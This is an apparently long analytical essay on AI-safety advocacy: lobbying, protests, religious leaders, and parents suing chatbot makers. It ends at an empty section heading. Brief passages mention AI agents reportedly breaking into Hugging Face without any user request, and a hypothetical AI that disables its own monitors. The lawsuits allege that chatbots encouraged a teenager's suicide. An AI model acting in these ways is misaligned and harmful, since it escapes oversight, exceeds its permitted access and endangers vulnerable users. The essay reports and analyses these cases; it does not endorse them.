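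His longer reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, proposes counting what viewers do. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video almost entirely about getting viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video by ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, the creator believes from conversations with both, led to far fewer emails. He gives no email count for the second video, and the two audiences may have differed. Still, a clear request probably matters more than reach for getting people to write to their representatives.

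The video's selling point was that sending an email takes 17 seconds. At that speed, 2,000 emails take less than ten hours in total. Making emails easier to send produces more of them, but an aide who knows how little effort they took will give each one less weight.

Adverts are an even weaker signal, because an organisation with money can buy them without having any supporters. They serve Kollman's other purpose, which is to get more people to care. A lawmaker can judge whether they worked only by what residents do afterwards.

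### Local groups and protest

Local chapters can provide contact that a lawmaker's office takes seriously. ControlAI invites Americans to join its Citizens Chapters, where they can meet others nearby who share their concerns. Members can visit the same district office several times a year, and staff get to know them.

Advocates can also talk to their neighbours, though progress will be slow. The head of CeSIA cites research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of public opinion past about 3% of other people. The head of CeSIA concludes that several independent people need to repeat the message, which a chapter can do better than a single visitor.

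Protesting takes more effort than writing or signing, so a large crowd is strong evidence that people care, but a small one can suggest that few do. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most were men and nearly all were white. A politician who saw the pictures might reasonably have concluded that few voters cared about superintelligence, even though polls showed widespread unease about AI. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, has said that its protests are small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

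Some protesters have tried to make up for low numbers with personal sacrifice. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, says that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company but coming back every day does. A hunger strike shows how strongly a few people feel, but it isn't evidence that many voters agree with them. These strikers also addressed companies rather than lawmakers.

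### How pressure and briefings help each other

Public pressure gives lawmakers a reason to use the help that lobbying offers. García Martínez describes how ControlAI combined the two in the British Parliament. It won its first ten or so supporters slowly, then added more at a steady pace. Once it had 40 to 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and more constituents used the email tool. She writes that this made the problem more salient, and that MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw trusted colleagues doing so. Because the emails and introductions increased at the same time, it isn't possible to separate their effects from her account alone.

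The Big Ask is the clearest example of a successful campaign that combined public mobilisation with lobbying. While constituents wrote letters, Friends of the Earth built a coalition of more than 100 organisations and had a team lobbying Parliament. The government included a climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. lgonza calculates that briefings recruited more parliamentarians per member of staff than letter-writing campaigns did, but adds that the campaigns behind the climate law and the EU referendum also built public support. These two successes suggest that broad public support helps turn parliamentarians' backing into law, but they don't show how often it is enough.

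In America, public campaigns now have a specific bill to promote. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Sanders at their institute's offices in February 2026. On 3 September he announced his bill to ban superintelligence, which made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI, which advised on the bill, had been helping people write in favour of such a law. This doesn't prove that the messages or the meeting led Sanders to act, since he has campaigned against powerful companies for decades. However, constituents can now ask their senators to co-sponsor the bill, and senators will find that request much harder to answer with general sympathy.

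### Where they collide

Constituents who say they are worried about AI may want incompatible things. ControlAI, for example, won't back a moratorium on data centres, while a caller from a town with a proposed data centre may want only that. If an office counts ControlAI's supporters and that caller together as people who want AI regulated, the lawmaker can claim to have responded to all of them by backing whichever measure is easiest.

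In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht considers this a serious weakness in using a popular movement to support expert proposals. The experts have to convince a politician that voters will reward a particular policy, and that promise becomes less believable the further the policy is from what the movement wants.

Leicht also worries about astroturfing, the practice of making an organised campaign look spontaneous. In 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht argues that popular opposition to the ban influenced them so much because they thought it was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, he argues, the ban's supporters could have discredited that opposition. Officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded AI safety groups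 and dismissing much of the advice they could connect to the main donors.

Kollman's account suggests that public support can still be meaningful when someone has paid to organise it. A donor can pay for a mailing list and a coach to Washington, but people who don't care about the issue will rarely give up a day to make the trip. Lawmakers would be wrong to ignore those who come, though they can reasonably ask how many others came without help. Advocates who say openly who funds them can reduce the risk of being ignored.

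Inside groups can also lose access because of something an ally said. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Transformer reports that Sherman regretted his words and said he had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. A legislator who had just met the Center's staff was unlikely to follow that clarification.

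Angry callers are a more ordinary problem, because in a small office the aide who takes their calls may also decide whether to give an advocate half an hour. A script that asks callers to give their town, make one request and thank the staff takes little effort to write and makes the aide less likely to resent the whole subject.

### Radical flanks

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose aims or methods are more extreme than the rest. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) tested its effect on moderates in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and about another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other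 group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

When another group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, identified with it more and so supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

PauseAI's aim of a worldwide halt to training more powerful systems is radical by the standards of most legislation, but its tactics are moderate, and Transformer notes that it does not allow members to do anything illegal. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues suggest that PauseAI is unlikely to make a group such as Encode more popular with the public. It might still make a licensing bill look like a compromise to a lawmaker, but the experiments didn't measure effects on bargaining.

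Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is closer to the radical group in the experiments, but the findings may still not apply to it. Participants read about both groups together and could easily tell them apart, whereas most voters have probably never heard of any AI safety organisation. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly separate from them, but doubts that AI safety groups could be that separate when they share donors. The experiments also measured what ordinary people thought shortly after reading a description, and a legislator who has to defend a meeting may react differently.

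Real campaigns provide weaker but more realistic evidence. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said it had failed. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that the protests nevertheless drew more attention to insulation, and that moderate groups then won policy changes. Energy prices were also rising sharply at the time, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway.

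Rogers warns that violence can damage a whole movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a person described as a senior member of Stop AI purportedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Nobody has measured how either event affected support for moderate groups, and advocates have no good reason to assume that looking moderate by comparison will help them when the suspect had used PauseAI's server.

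### The argument over a mass movement

Elmore made an early case for a mass movement in 2023. She argued that voters' support would help politicians resist the AI industry's lobbyists, so advocates would have to concede less in negotiations, and that public distrust would give companies more reason to accept outside testing. She chose "pause" as the message because it is short and hard to misread, and it puts the burden on companies to prove their systems are safe. Critics told her that a slogan isn't a policy. She answered that legislatures write the details anyway, and that the public's role is to make clear what the law should achieve.

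Policies won by insiders have also proved fragile. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules that safety advocates wanted, but Trump rescinded it. A public movement can't guarantee that a law will last, but politicians who repeal a popular law have to justify their decision to voters.

Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach* that the public would be easy to persuade. He had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. This is weak evidence because the study had no comparison group, 20 participants were his friends and relatives, and participants rated their own change on a scale with three options for "more concerned" and only one for "less". The differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

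Leicht objects that AI safety is an unusually bad subject for a mass movement, however many people join. Researchers keep revising which policies would help. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by now be demanding something unworkable, and supporters often treat a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so an AI safety movement would have little to guide it and might drift towards related popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies in general.

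Elmore's distinction between the purpose of a law and its wording helps here, because a purpose such as "Don't build what you can't control" doesn't go out of date when a computing threshold does. The distinction helps less when a movement has to choose between two bills that are both presented as serving that purpose. Supporters who joined because of data centres or jobs may choose differently from those who joined because of superintelligence. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance with wider anti-AI groups to be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gives the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example.

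Rogers thinks experts underestimate how well the public can handle complicated subjects. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If advocates stay away to keep their message accurate, other people will interpret the public's anger for lawmakers.

Both sides fear that AI will become a partisan issue. Elmore imagined in 2023 that Trump might adopt the phrase "Pause AI" and that his opponents would reject it overnight. Instead, Trump has dismissed the alarm as a hoax and Sanders has proposed the ban. This supports her view that politicians would take sides on AI whether or not advocates went to the public. It also means that a movement starting now would have to recruit people whose party has already told them what to think.

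A narrow movement may be unrepresentative as well as small. Transformer cites a 2025 report by Seismic that found women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety and few were at the March protest. McCoy says organisers should put the people most affected at the centre because they will fight hardest. These include graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by fake sexual images. Preventing extinction may not be among their priorities, which is the drift Leicht expects.

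Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, cites as a precedent the campaign against the slave trade, in which parliamentarians, former slaves and religious leaders combined lobbying with growing popular support. That campaign took 20 years, from 1787 until Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years would need to succeed much faster.

Leicht would prefer separate organisations that each speak for a particular group, such as workers or artists, on the AI issues that group cares about. He cites Encode as an example to follow, because it combined its standing as a youth organisation with work on legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups are harder for outsiders to capture, and one group's mistakes would do less damage to the others. But his warning about mismatched demands applies to them too, since a senator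 who helps pass a law on abuse images can give Encode's young members what they asked for without doing anything about loss of control.

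## Working with faith leaders

Churches, mosques and synagogues already speak for particular groups of people, so an advocate who wins one over doesn't have to build a following from nothing. On a draft web page titled *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, The Alliance for Secure AI tells pastors that they speak every week to communities lawmakers rarely reach, across generations and political coalitions. The group also wants their moral vocabulary. Clergy can add to engineers' explanations of what an AI system does because they have long experience of arguing about what people should and shouldn't make.

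Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, quotes Chris MacKenzie of ARI, who says faith leaders have a real impact on members of Congress guided by their faith, especially on the right. White evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters, and most support a president who has called the alarm about AI a hoax. Advocates hope these voters will accept warnings about AI from a pastor that they would not accept from a Democrat or a computer scientist.

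### What clergy want for themselves

Most clergy have more immediate questions about AI. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* reports a survey in which two-thirds of church leaders used AI for research, communication and preparing sermons. In a separate Barna Group study, 48% of respondents said they would let AI help with their spiritual growth. A minister may therefore be wondering whether to prepare sermons with a chatbot, and what to tell a parishioner who confides in one.

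The Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission has published two guides to such questions. RaShan Frost, the commission's research director, says in CBN News' *AI Starting to Replace Christian Community and Spirit-Led Sermon Prep?* that preachers who use AI to prepare sermons bypass the process by which the Holy Spirit illuminates scripture. He also fears that people will talk to machines instead of one another. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student who interviewed 40 faith leaders, told Chow that many felt the rush to develop AI was leaving their communities behind.

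None of these concerns requires a belief that AI could escape human control. The Alliance for Secure AI tries to help with the everyday questions too. It offers pastors a handbook with model church policies, sermon ideas and a benediction, along with an eight-week study course for small groups. This resembles the help ControlAI gives short-staffed lawmakers, and it may have the same limitation, which is that most of the people who accept it already agree.

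Members of the Alliance's coalition don't have to endorse a policy or say anything in public, and they can sign privately just to receive a monthly digest. These terms will attract more clergy, but they make the number of signatories a poor measure of how many would preach about AI or call a senator.

### What churches have said on their own authority

When Robert Prevost became pope in May 2025, he chose the name Leo XIV partly because Leo XIII had led the Church during the Industrial Revolution. On 25 May 2026 he unveiled his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), a letter of authoritative teaching to Catholics. The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost* quotes his demand that AI be "disarmed", meaning freed from purposes that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death.

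A commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, notes that the encyclical also discusses education, health care, work and war, and warns against lethal autonomous weapons. Subsidiarity is the Catholic teaching that the smallest body able to deal with a problem should do so. Leo applies it to AI and wants several levels of society to share decisions about regulation. American Catholics can easily use the teaching to defend state AI laws. It is less clearly useful to a campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, although a Catholic could argue that only an international body can deal with a danger that crosses borders.

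The US Conference of Catholic Bishops announced a task force on AI and human dignity on 16 September 2026. According to Angelus News, more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill that day to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and laws to protect children online. The task force's chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, says it is carrying out the encyclical, and a group of bishops had already sent Congress recommendations in June 2025. Amodei's call for a slowdown, published four days before the announcement, therefore probably didn't start the bishops' work.

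The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) describes those recommendations. The bishops wanted human oversight of weapons and employment decisions, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI. They also warned about data centres' use of water and electricity. The task force will press for legislation, teach dioceses how AI works, keep talking to developers and report to the Vatican's AI commission, but Cantú has given no timetable.

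The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. Its president, Walter Kim, told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI raises "the larger question of what does it mean to be human". The association had earlier joined a coalition that urged the House of Representatives to rein in chatbots, and it was among the groups represented in a letter defending state AI laws. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August.

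The day after Leo unveiled the encyclical, Elder Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told a conference in Athens that AI needs a moral compass. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026) reports that researchers from four universities presented studies there showing systematic religious bias in AI systems. Gong wants people from many traditions to keep testing for this bias. Rabbi Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies told the same conference that a few people hold AI's power, but that it could empower many.

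Gong's idea of a moral compass is close to alignment, because both require a system to behave well when nobody is giving it instructions. Researchers have difficulty checking that training has produced such a compass. A chatbot could describe every religion fairly and still disable the systems that monitor it when it had a reason to.

### Programmes that safety groups fund or convene

The Future of Life Institute has the largest documented faith programme of any AI safety group. It says about 84% of people worldwide follow a traditional religion, but their views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists meetings since 2024 with Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi, and Hindu thinkers and officials in India.

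In October 2024 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, asked the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between useful AI tools and a "digital god" that people could not control. In September 2025 he joined Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell at a Vatican workshop led by Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The workshop produced an appeal to Leo for moral red lines, including a ban on developing superintelligence. The encyclical followed eight months later. The appeal deserves little credit for this, because Leo had been speaking about AI since he became pope and the Vatican had published a long document on the subject in January 2025.

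The institute also helped with an open letter from evangelical leaders, which the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent to President Trump on 21 May 2025. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first presidential campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that representatives of the institute shared the letter with journalists. Moore launched it at a conference where he and Tegmark sat on the same panel.

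In 2026 the Future of Life Institute offered religious projects up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* describes 16 winning projects, 11 of them Christian. One will support a Latter-day Saint conference and a multifaith AI council in Utah. Another will help the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, discuss AI on its podcast and at its women's conference. A Reform Jewish project will teach rabbis about AI, and in another project Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration of principles.

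Grantees can't spend the money on lobbying, which under American law broadly means trying to influence particular legislation. They can teach a congregation about loss of control or publish a list of red lines, but they would need other money to campaign for Senator Sanders's ban.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a smaller project with the organisation AI and Faith. The institute's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes a pilot with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The pilot gives leaders a curriculum on AI's threats and opportunities so they can teach their own communities. Because the curriculum covers both, it is more like adult education than a campaign, and some people who take it may decide they aren't worried.

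Some organisers work on particular policies instead. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to use the annual defence bill to preempt, or override, state AI laws. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* credits the letter to a coalition called Word & Wisdom. His employer, ARI, publicised the letter. The signatories included leaders from groups that probably disagree on most other issues, such as Mormon Women for Ethical Government, the Jewish Earth Alliance and the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel.

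Church initiatives and advocates' programmes sometimes involve the same people. Gong, who spoke in Athens as a leader of his church, had also spoken in November 2025 at a Salt Lake City meeting organised by a group that the Future of Life Institute supports. Such events may therefore not be independent religious responses to AI.

### What each text asks for

Religious leaders and their secular allies often share a worry but want different policies.

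| Religious text | Its requests | What secular allies want |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical letter to Trump, May 2025 | An advisory council that includes people of faith; victory in the AI race; no smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control | The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Letter from 43 faith leaders, November 2025 | No preemption of state AI laws in the defence bill | ARI wants the same |
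| US bishops' requests, 2025 and 2026 | Human oversight of hiring and weapons; child protection; accountable government use; safety guardrails | ARI, Encode and others want binding federal safety standards and independent audits |
| Gong's Athens speech, May 2026 | Continuing tests of how AI treats religion | The same groups want tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour |

Faith leaders and AI safety advocates agree most closely in the letter from the 43 leaders, because it made a single specific request, that Congress not preempt state AI laws. Its reasons were broader than those of most AI safety groups. The signatories argued that preemption would shut communities of faith out of decisions about schools, courts, hospitals and homes, and they mentioned the dignity of work, human intellect and consent. Someone could sign for all of those reasons without knowing about the risk of losing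 control of AI.

The gap is widest in the evangelical letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces it in full. The signatories say they don't want the AI revolution to slow down. "There is no alternative. We must win," they write, but they add that victory must not come at any cost. They oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They don't say which commitment the United States should break if it could win only by building such a machine first.

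When the institute invited grant proposals, it quoted the line about uncontrollable machines as a model red line but left out the line about winning. The quoted line does express the institute's main concern, but a reader of the announcement could easily think the signatories wanted a slowdown, which they had explicitly rejected.

Even so, the letter may have been useful to advocates. Perrigo points out that the White House's AI team was full of advisers who dismissed the danger of a hostile, uncontrollable AI, while two of the president's religious allies were taking it seriously. The two allies might not have signed a letter that also told him to stop racing China.

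The bishops' phrase "human oversight" can also mean different things. For a hiring system, it means that a manager can understand and overturn a decision to reject an applicant. When safety groups apply it to a frontier model, they mean that the developer can correct the model or shut it down. Congress could give the bishops everything they asked for on hiring without imposing any duty on the company training the model. The bishops' request on weapons is closer to what safety groups mean, although a general who lets a drone choose its targets gives up control deliberately.

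Some Catholic specialists have gone further than the bishops' formal requests. In *Experts*, the reporter Gina Christian (2026) quotes Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist in the Vatican's working group on AI, as saying that the judgement of the people closest to the technology deserves great respect. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who himself runs the firm behind Magisterium AI, a Catholic question-answering service, called the warnings from AI company leaders "reasonable" and "overdue".

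### Where doctrine fits loss of control

The encyclical compares the pursuit of AI with the Tower of Babel, the story in Genesis of people who try to build a tower up to heaven. The comparison suits a sermon about pride, or a criticism of companies that seek enormous power and expect everyone else to live with the result. It is a poor explanation of how an AI system could get out of control, because the tower never does anything its builders didn't intend. And God stops the work by confusing the builders' language so that they can no longer cooperate, whereas advocates of a slowdown want companies and governments to cooperate more.

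Comparing AI to an idol also has a 	drawback, because it doesn't describe loss of control well. In its January 2025 document, the Vatican warned against putting something people have made in the place of God, and called AI "a pale reflection of humanity". Biblical idols are powerless, with mouths that don't speak and eyes that don't see, and people are foolish to rely on them. The comparison supports a warning against handing over human judgement to a chatbot, but loss of control involves a machine that is too powerful. A pastor who objects to AI as an idol would also object to a perfectly safe superintelligence, so better safety tests wouldn't answer the objection.

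Dignity and work also matter whether or not anyone can control AI. Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome, told Chow that labour is important for the inner growth and community ties it fosters, as well as for what it produces. A controllable AI system could still take away that work. Clergy who make this argument may be reliable allies on jobs, but they would have little reason to drop it if companies solved the control problem.

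Paragraph 99 of the encyclical bears more directly on control. In it Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences, feel no joy or pain and lack a moral conscience. Advocates can agree with this, since a program that pursues the wrong goal doesn't need feelings to do damage. However, some Christians go from "it isn't a person" to "it's just a tool", which is how the church planter Roy Moran described AI to The Lion. In that view, danger comes only from people who use it badly. The attack on Hugging Face is a useful counterexample, because no user had asked OpenAI's agents to break into that company.

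*The Future and the Artificial*, by a Muslim contributor to the Future of Life Institute's website, describes a good future as one where individuals and whole communities can still refuse to have AI in their infrastructure, devices and institutions. A society that can't refuse AI has lost some control over it, even if no AI system has acted against human instructions. But refusal offers only limited protection, because a town that keeps AI out of its schools and hospitals would still suffer if an AI system built elsewhere brought down the electricity grid.

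The Alliance for Secure AI appeals to clergy through the prophet Ezekiel, whom God appoints as a watchman. In the passage, a watchman who sees an army coming and fails to sound the trumpet is answerable for the deaths that follow. Advocates ask pastors to take on a similar duty to warn people about a danger that has not yet arrived. But Ezekiel's watchman sees the army himself, while a pastor has to rely on experts who disagree. The Alliance tells pastors that they don't need to be technologists. That is reasonable when pastors speak about human dignity, but a pastor who announces that superintelligence is coming is making a factual claim and should know how disputed it is.

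### When a warning sounds like prophecy

Pastor Joseph Hutchinson of Gospel Light Baptist Church in South Carolina recently preached on AI and the Book of Revelation, which describes the end of the world. He told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". The sermon answered questions from his members, and he told Higgins that their anxiety about AI exceeds anything he has heard in about 50 years of preaching.

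Hutchinson nevertheless agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. He is troubled for people who aren't ready for what he sees coming, but he isn't scared, because he expects the rapture, when Christ will take believers to heaven. To him, AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe seem to confirm the Bible. This is awkward for advocates because, although the pastor takes the danger seriously and preaches about it, his listeners may conclude that they should prepare their souls instead of calling Congress.

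One preacher can't show how common this response is, and people who believe in the end times do support laws on other subjects. Opponents of AI regulation can also use the same imagery. The investor Peter Thiel has suggested in lectures that the antichrist might use fear of AI to gain political power. Andrea Sparks, who campaigns against online child exploitation in Texas, told Chow that hearing regulation linked to the antichrist "blew my mind". Advocates who speak in churches would do better to describe companies' choices than to invoke prophecy, because a congregation can ask for different choices.

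### Who is using whom

The evangelical letter doesn't mention the Future of Life Institute, which publishes it and promoted it to the press. That isn't evidence that the institute paid for or wrote it, and the lines about winning the race and not slowing down suggest that the signatories kept their own views. But a pastor who learned of the connection only after signing might feel misled, and opponents could dismiss the letter as a safety group's work. A sentence about the institute's role would have reduced both risks.

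Applicants for the institute's grants had to propose red lines. The institute told them that each group should choose its own, but it also supplied examples and referred them to its official position on AI. A funder can legitimately support work it believes in. But if most grantees declare that uncontrollable AI is unacceptable, their declarations won't be independent evidence of what the world's religions think, because a tradition that saw no need for red lines would have struggled to get a grant.

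The institute publishes a list of the projects it funds, but a person who hears about AI on a church podcast is unlikely to check it. Speakers and study guides can name the funder at the start.

AI companies are courting religious leaders too. The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes months of private meetings between Anthropic and dozens of scholars from several faiths. Many of the scholars signed agreements not to disclose the company's unpublished research. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah wanted their help giving the company's Claude models a moral code. He also wanted to raise the possibility that the models are conscious.

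Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar from Israel and former computer engineer, left the meetings thinking that Olah's team treated Claude as a conscious being. Olah says he doesn't know whether AI models are conscious. The reporter interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers, many of whom arrived sceptical but left willing to take the idea seriously. Their accounts suggest that long private conversations can change clergy's minds about AI, though these scholars had agreed to spend days with the company. The accounts don't show that clergy would be as easily persuaded about extinction.

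If many clergy came to believe that AI systems have moral status, that could complicate the case for safety rules. A pastor who thinks a model might suffer could hesitate to support a law that lets officials shut it down. Catholics who accept Leo's denial in paragraph 99 don't have that reason to hesitate.

Olah disliked what the encyclical said about consciousness. According to Letters from Leo's *NYT*, a Catholic commentator's account of the investigation, Olah saw an advance copy, proposed withdrawing from the launch and privately lobbied papal advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. The passage stayed in the encyclical. After the report appeared, Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, said he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models.

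At the launch, Olah admitted that Anthropic and its rivals have incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and said that companies need thoughtful critics outside those incentives. The confidentiality agreements make that role harder, because scholars who have signed them can't publish everything that might support a criticism. The theologian David Decosimo complained that Anthropic was also "wining & dining them to the max".

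Anna Rowlands, a professor of Catholic social thought who was on the launch panel, wrote that some people welcomed Anthropic's presence as serious engagement, while others thought the Vatican was naive about corporate influence. Days later, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors. Negotiations for a deal that large normally start long before the kind of publicity a launch brings, so the Vatican probably didn't affect the sum, but a seat beside the pope could still improve the company's reputation with Catholics.

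The American bishops' meeting with technology companies in September was also private. About seven experts from four companies talked with roughly 30 bishops for two and a half hours, under rules that prevent Cantú from saying who said what. The bishops' main requests to Congress were already public by then, so outsiders can see whether the bishops weaken them after further meetings.

### Sermons, registrations and votes

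Advocates can count events and signatures, but nobody has measured how these affect congregations. The Alliance for Secure AI's faith programme held its first online meeting in June 2026, and the Alliance's *Virtual Convening* lists 59 registrations. If each of those people led a congregation of 150 and all preached about AI, they could reach about 8,850 people. The true number could be far lower, since the meeting was open to everyone and some people who register for online events don't attend.

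The clearest example of influence on policy comes from people who organise other religious leaders. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies co-runs the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of religious leaders, technologists and policy writers. According to Chow, its members wrote and circulated letters against preemption, and a working group shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. This is direct policy work with religious backing, and it doesn't establish that sermons changed any votes.

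A funder could find out whether study courses work by offering them to some congregations now and others a year later, choosing the order at random. The trial would have to be large, because people who worship together tend to think alike, so each extra person from the same congregation adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of people they need by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

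where m is the number surveyed in each congregation and ρ is how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. With 50 people per congregation and a ρ of 0.05, which is a guess, the multiplier is 3.45. A trial that would need 3,120 people to detect a five-point rise if everyone answered independently would therefore need about 10,800, in some 215 congregations.

A trial designed to detect a ten-point rise would need only about 53 congregations, which is realistic for a large denomination. The surveys should ask whether people have contacted a lawmaker, and about which bill. Hutchinson's congregation would probably score highly on concern about AI, but its pastor doesn't want development to slow down.

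## Working with parents and child-safety groups

Megan Garcia can speak about AI from her own family's experience, while pastors who warn about it usually rely on what experts say. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Garcia and other parents have since taken their cases to court, the press and Congress. They are campaigning about products that children already use, but some AI safety advocates hope they will also support rules for frontier AI.

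### From a lawsuit to a Senate vote

Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, a Western Journal opinion piece supporting federal legislation, summarises her allegations. She says a chatbot posing as a *Game of Thrones* character drew Sewell into a sexual attachment and dismissed his references to suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT took the place of his family and friends and offered to help him write a suicide note.

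Lawsuits like these create a public record. The complaint quotes the chat logs, journalists quote the complaint, and a senator's staff can read both. The public gets no such record if a company sends the family to private arbitration instead. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes a November hearing about the gaming platform Roblox. At the hearing, the law professor Myriam Gilles warned senators that families' right to sue means little if it ends in secret arbitration. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin had just introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration agreements when a child comes to harm online.

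Garcia and Matthew Raine testified on 16 September 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Six weeks later Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for children. The next day Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, though no law required it to. The company was facing lawsuits, bad press and a threatened ban at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most.

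The full Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with several of the parents in the room. Hawley told Fox News (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*) that the vote overcame a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

### What the cases have established

No court has decided whether a chatbot caused Sewell's or Adam's death. Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, which ended their cases without a ruling. The Raines' case continues, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, but that doesn't show how many would succeed.

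Suicide usually has several causes, so even disturbing chat logs can't prove why someone died. Garcia alleges in her lawsuit that when Sewell said he didn't know whether his suicide plan would work, the chatbot told him this wasn't a good reason not to go through with it. She told senators that it also encouraged him to "come home" to it instead of seeking help. Advocates can describe both exchanges as the family's allegations, which gives opponents less to correct.

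Statistics about chatbots and mental health need similar care. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. When Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, he said that more than 70% of American children were using "these AI products". He was probably referring to a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly.

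### The GUARD Act

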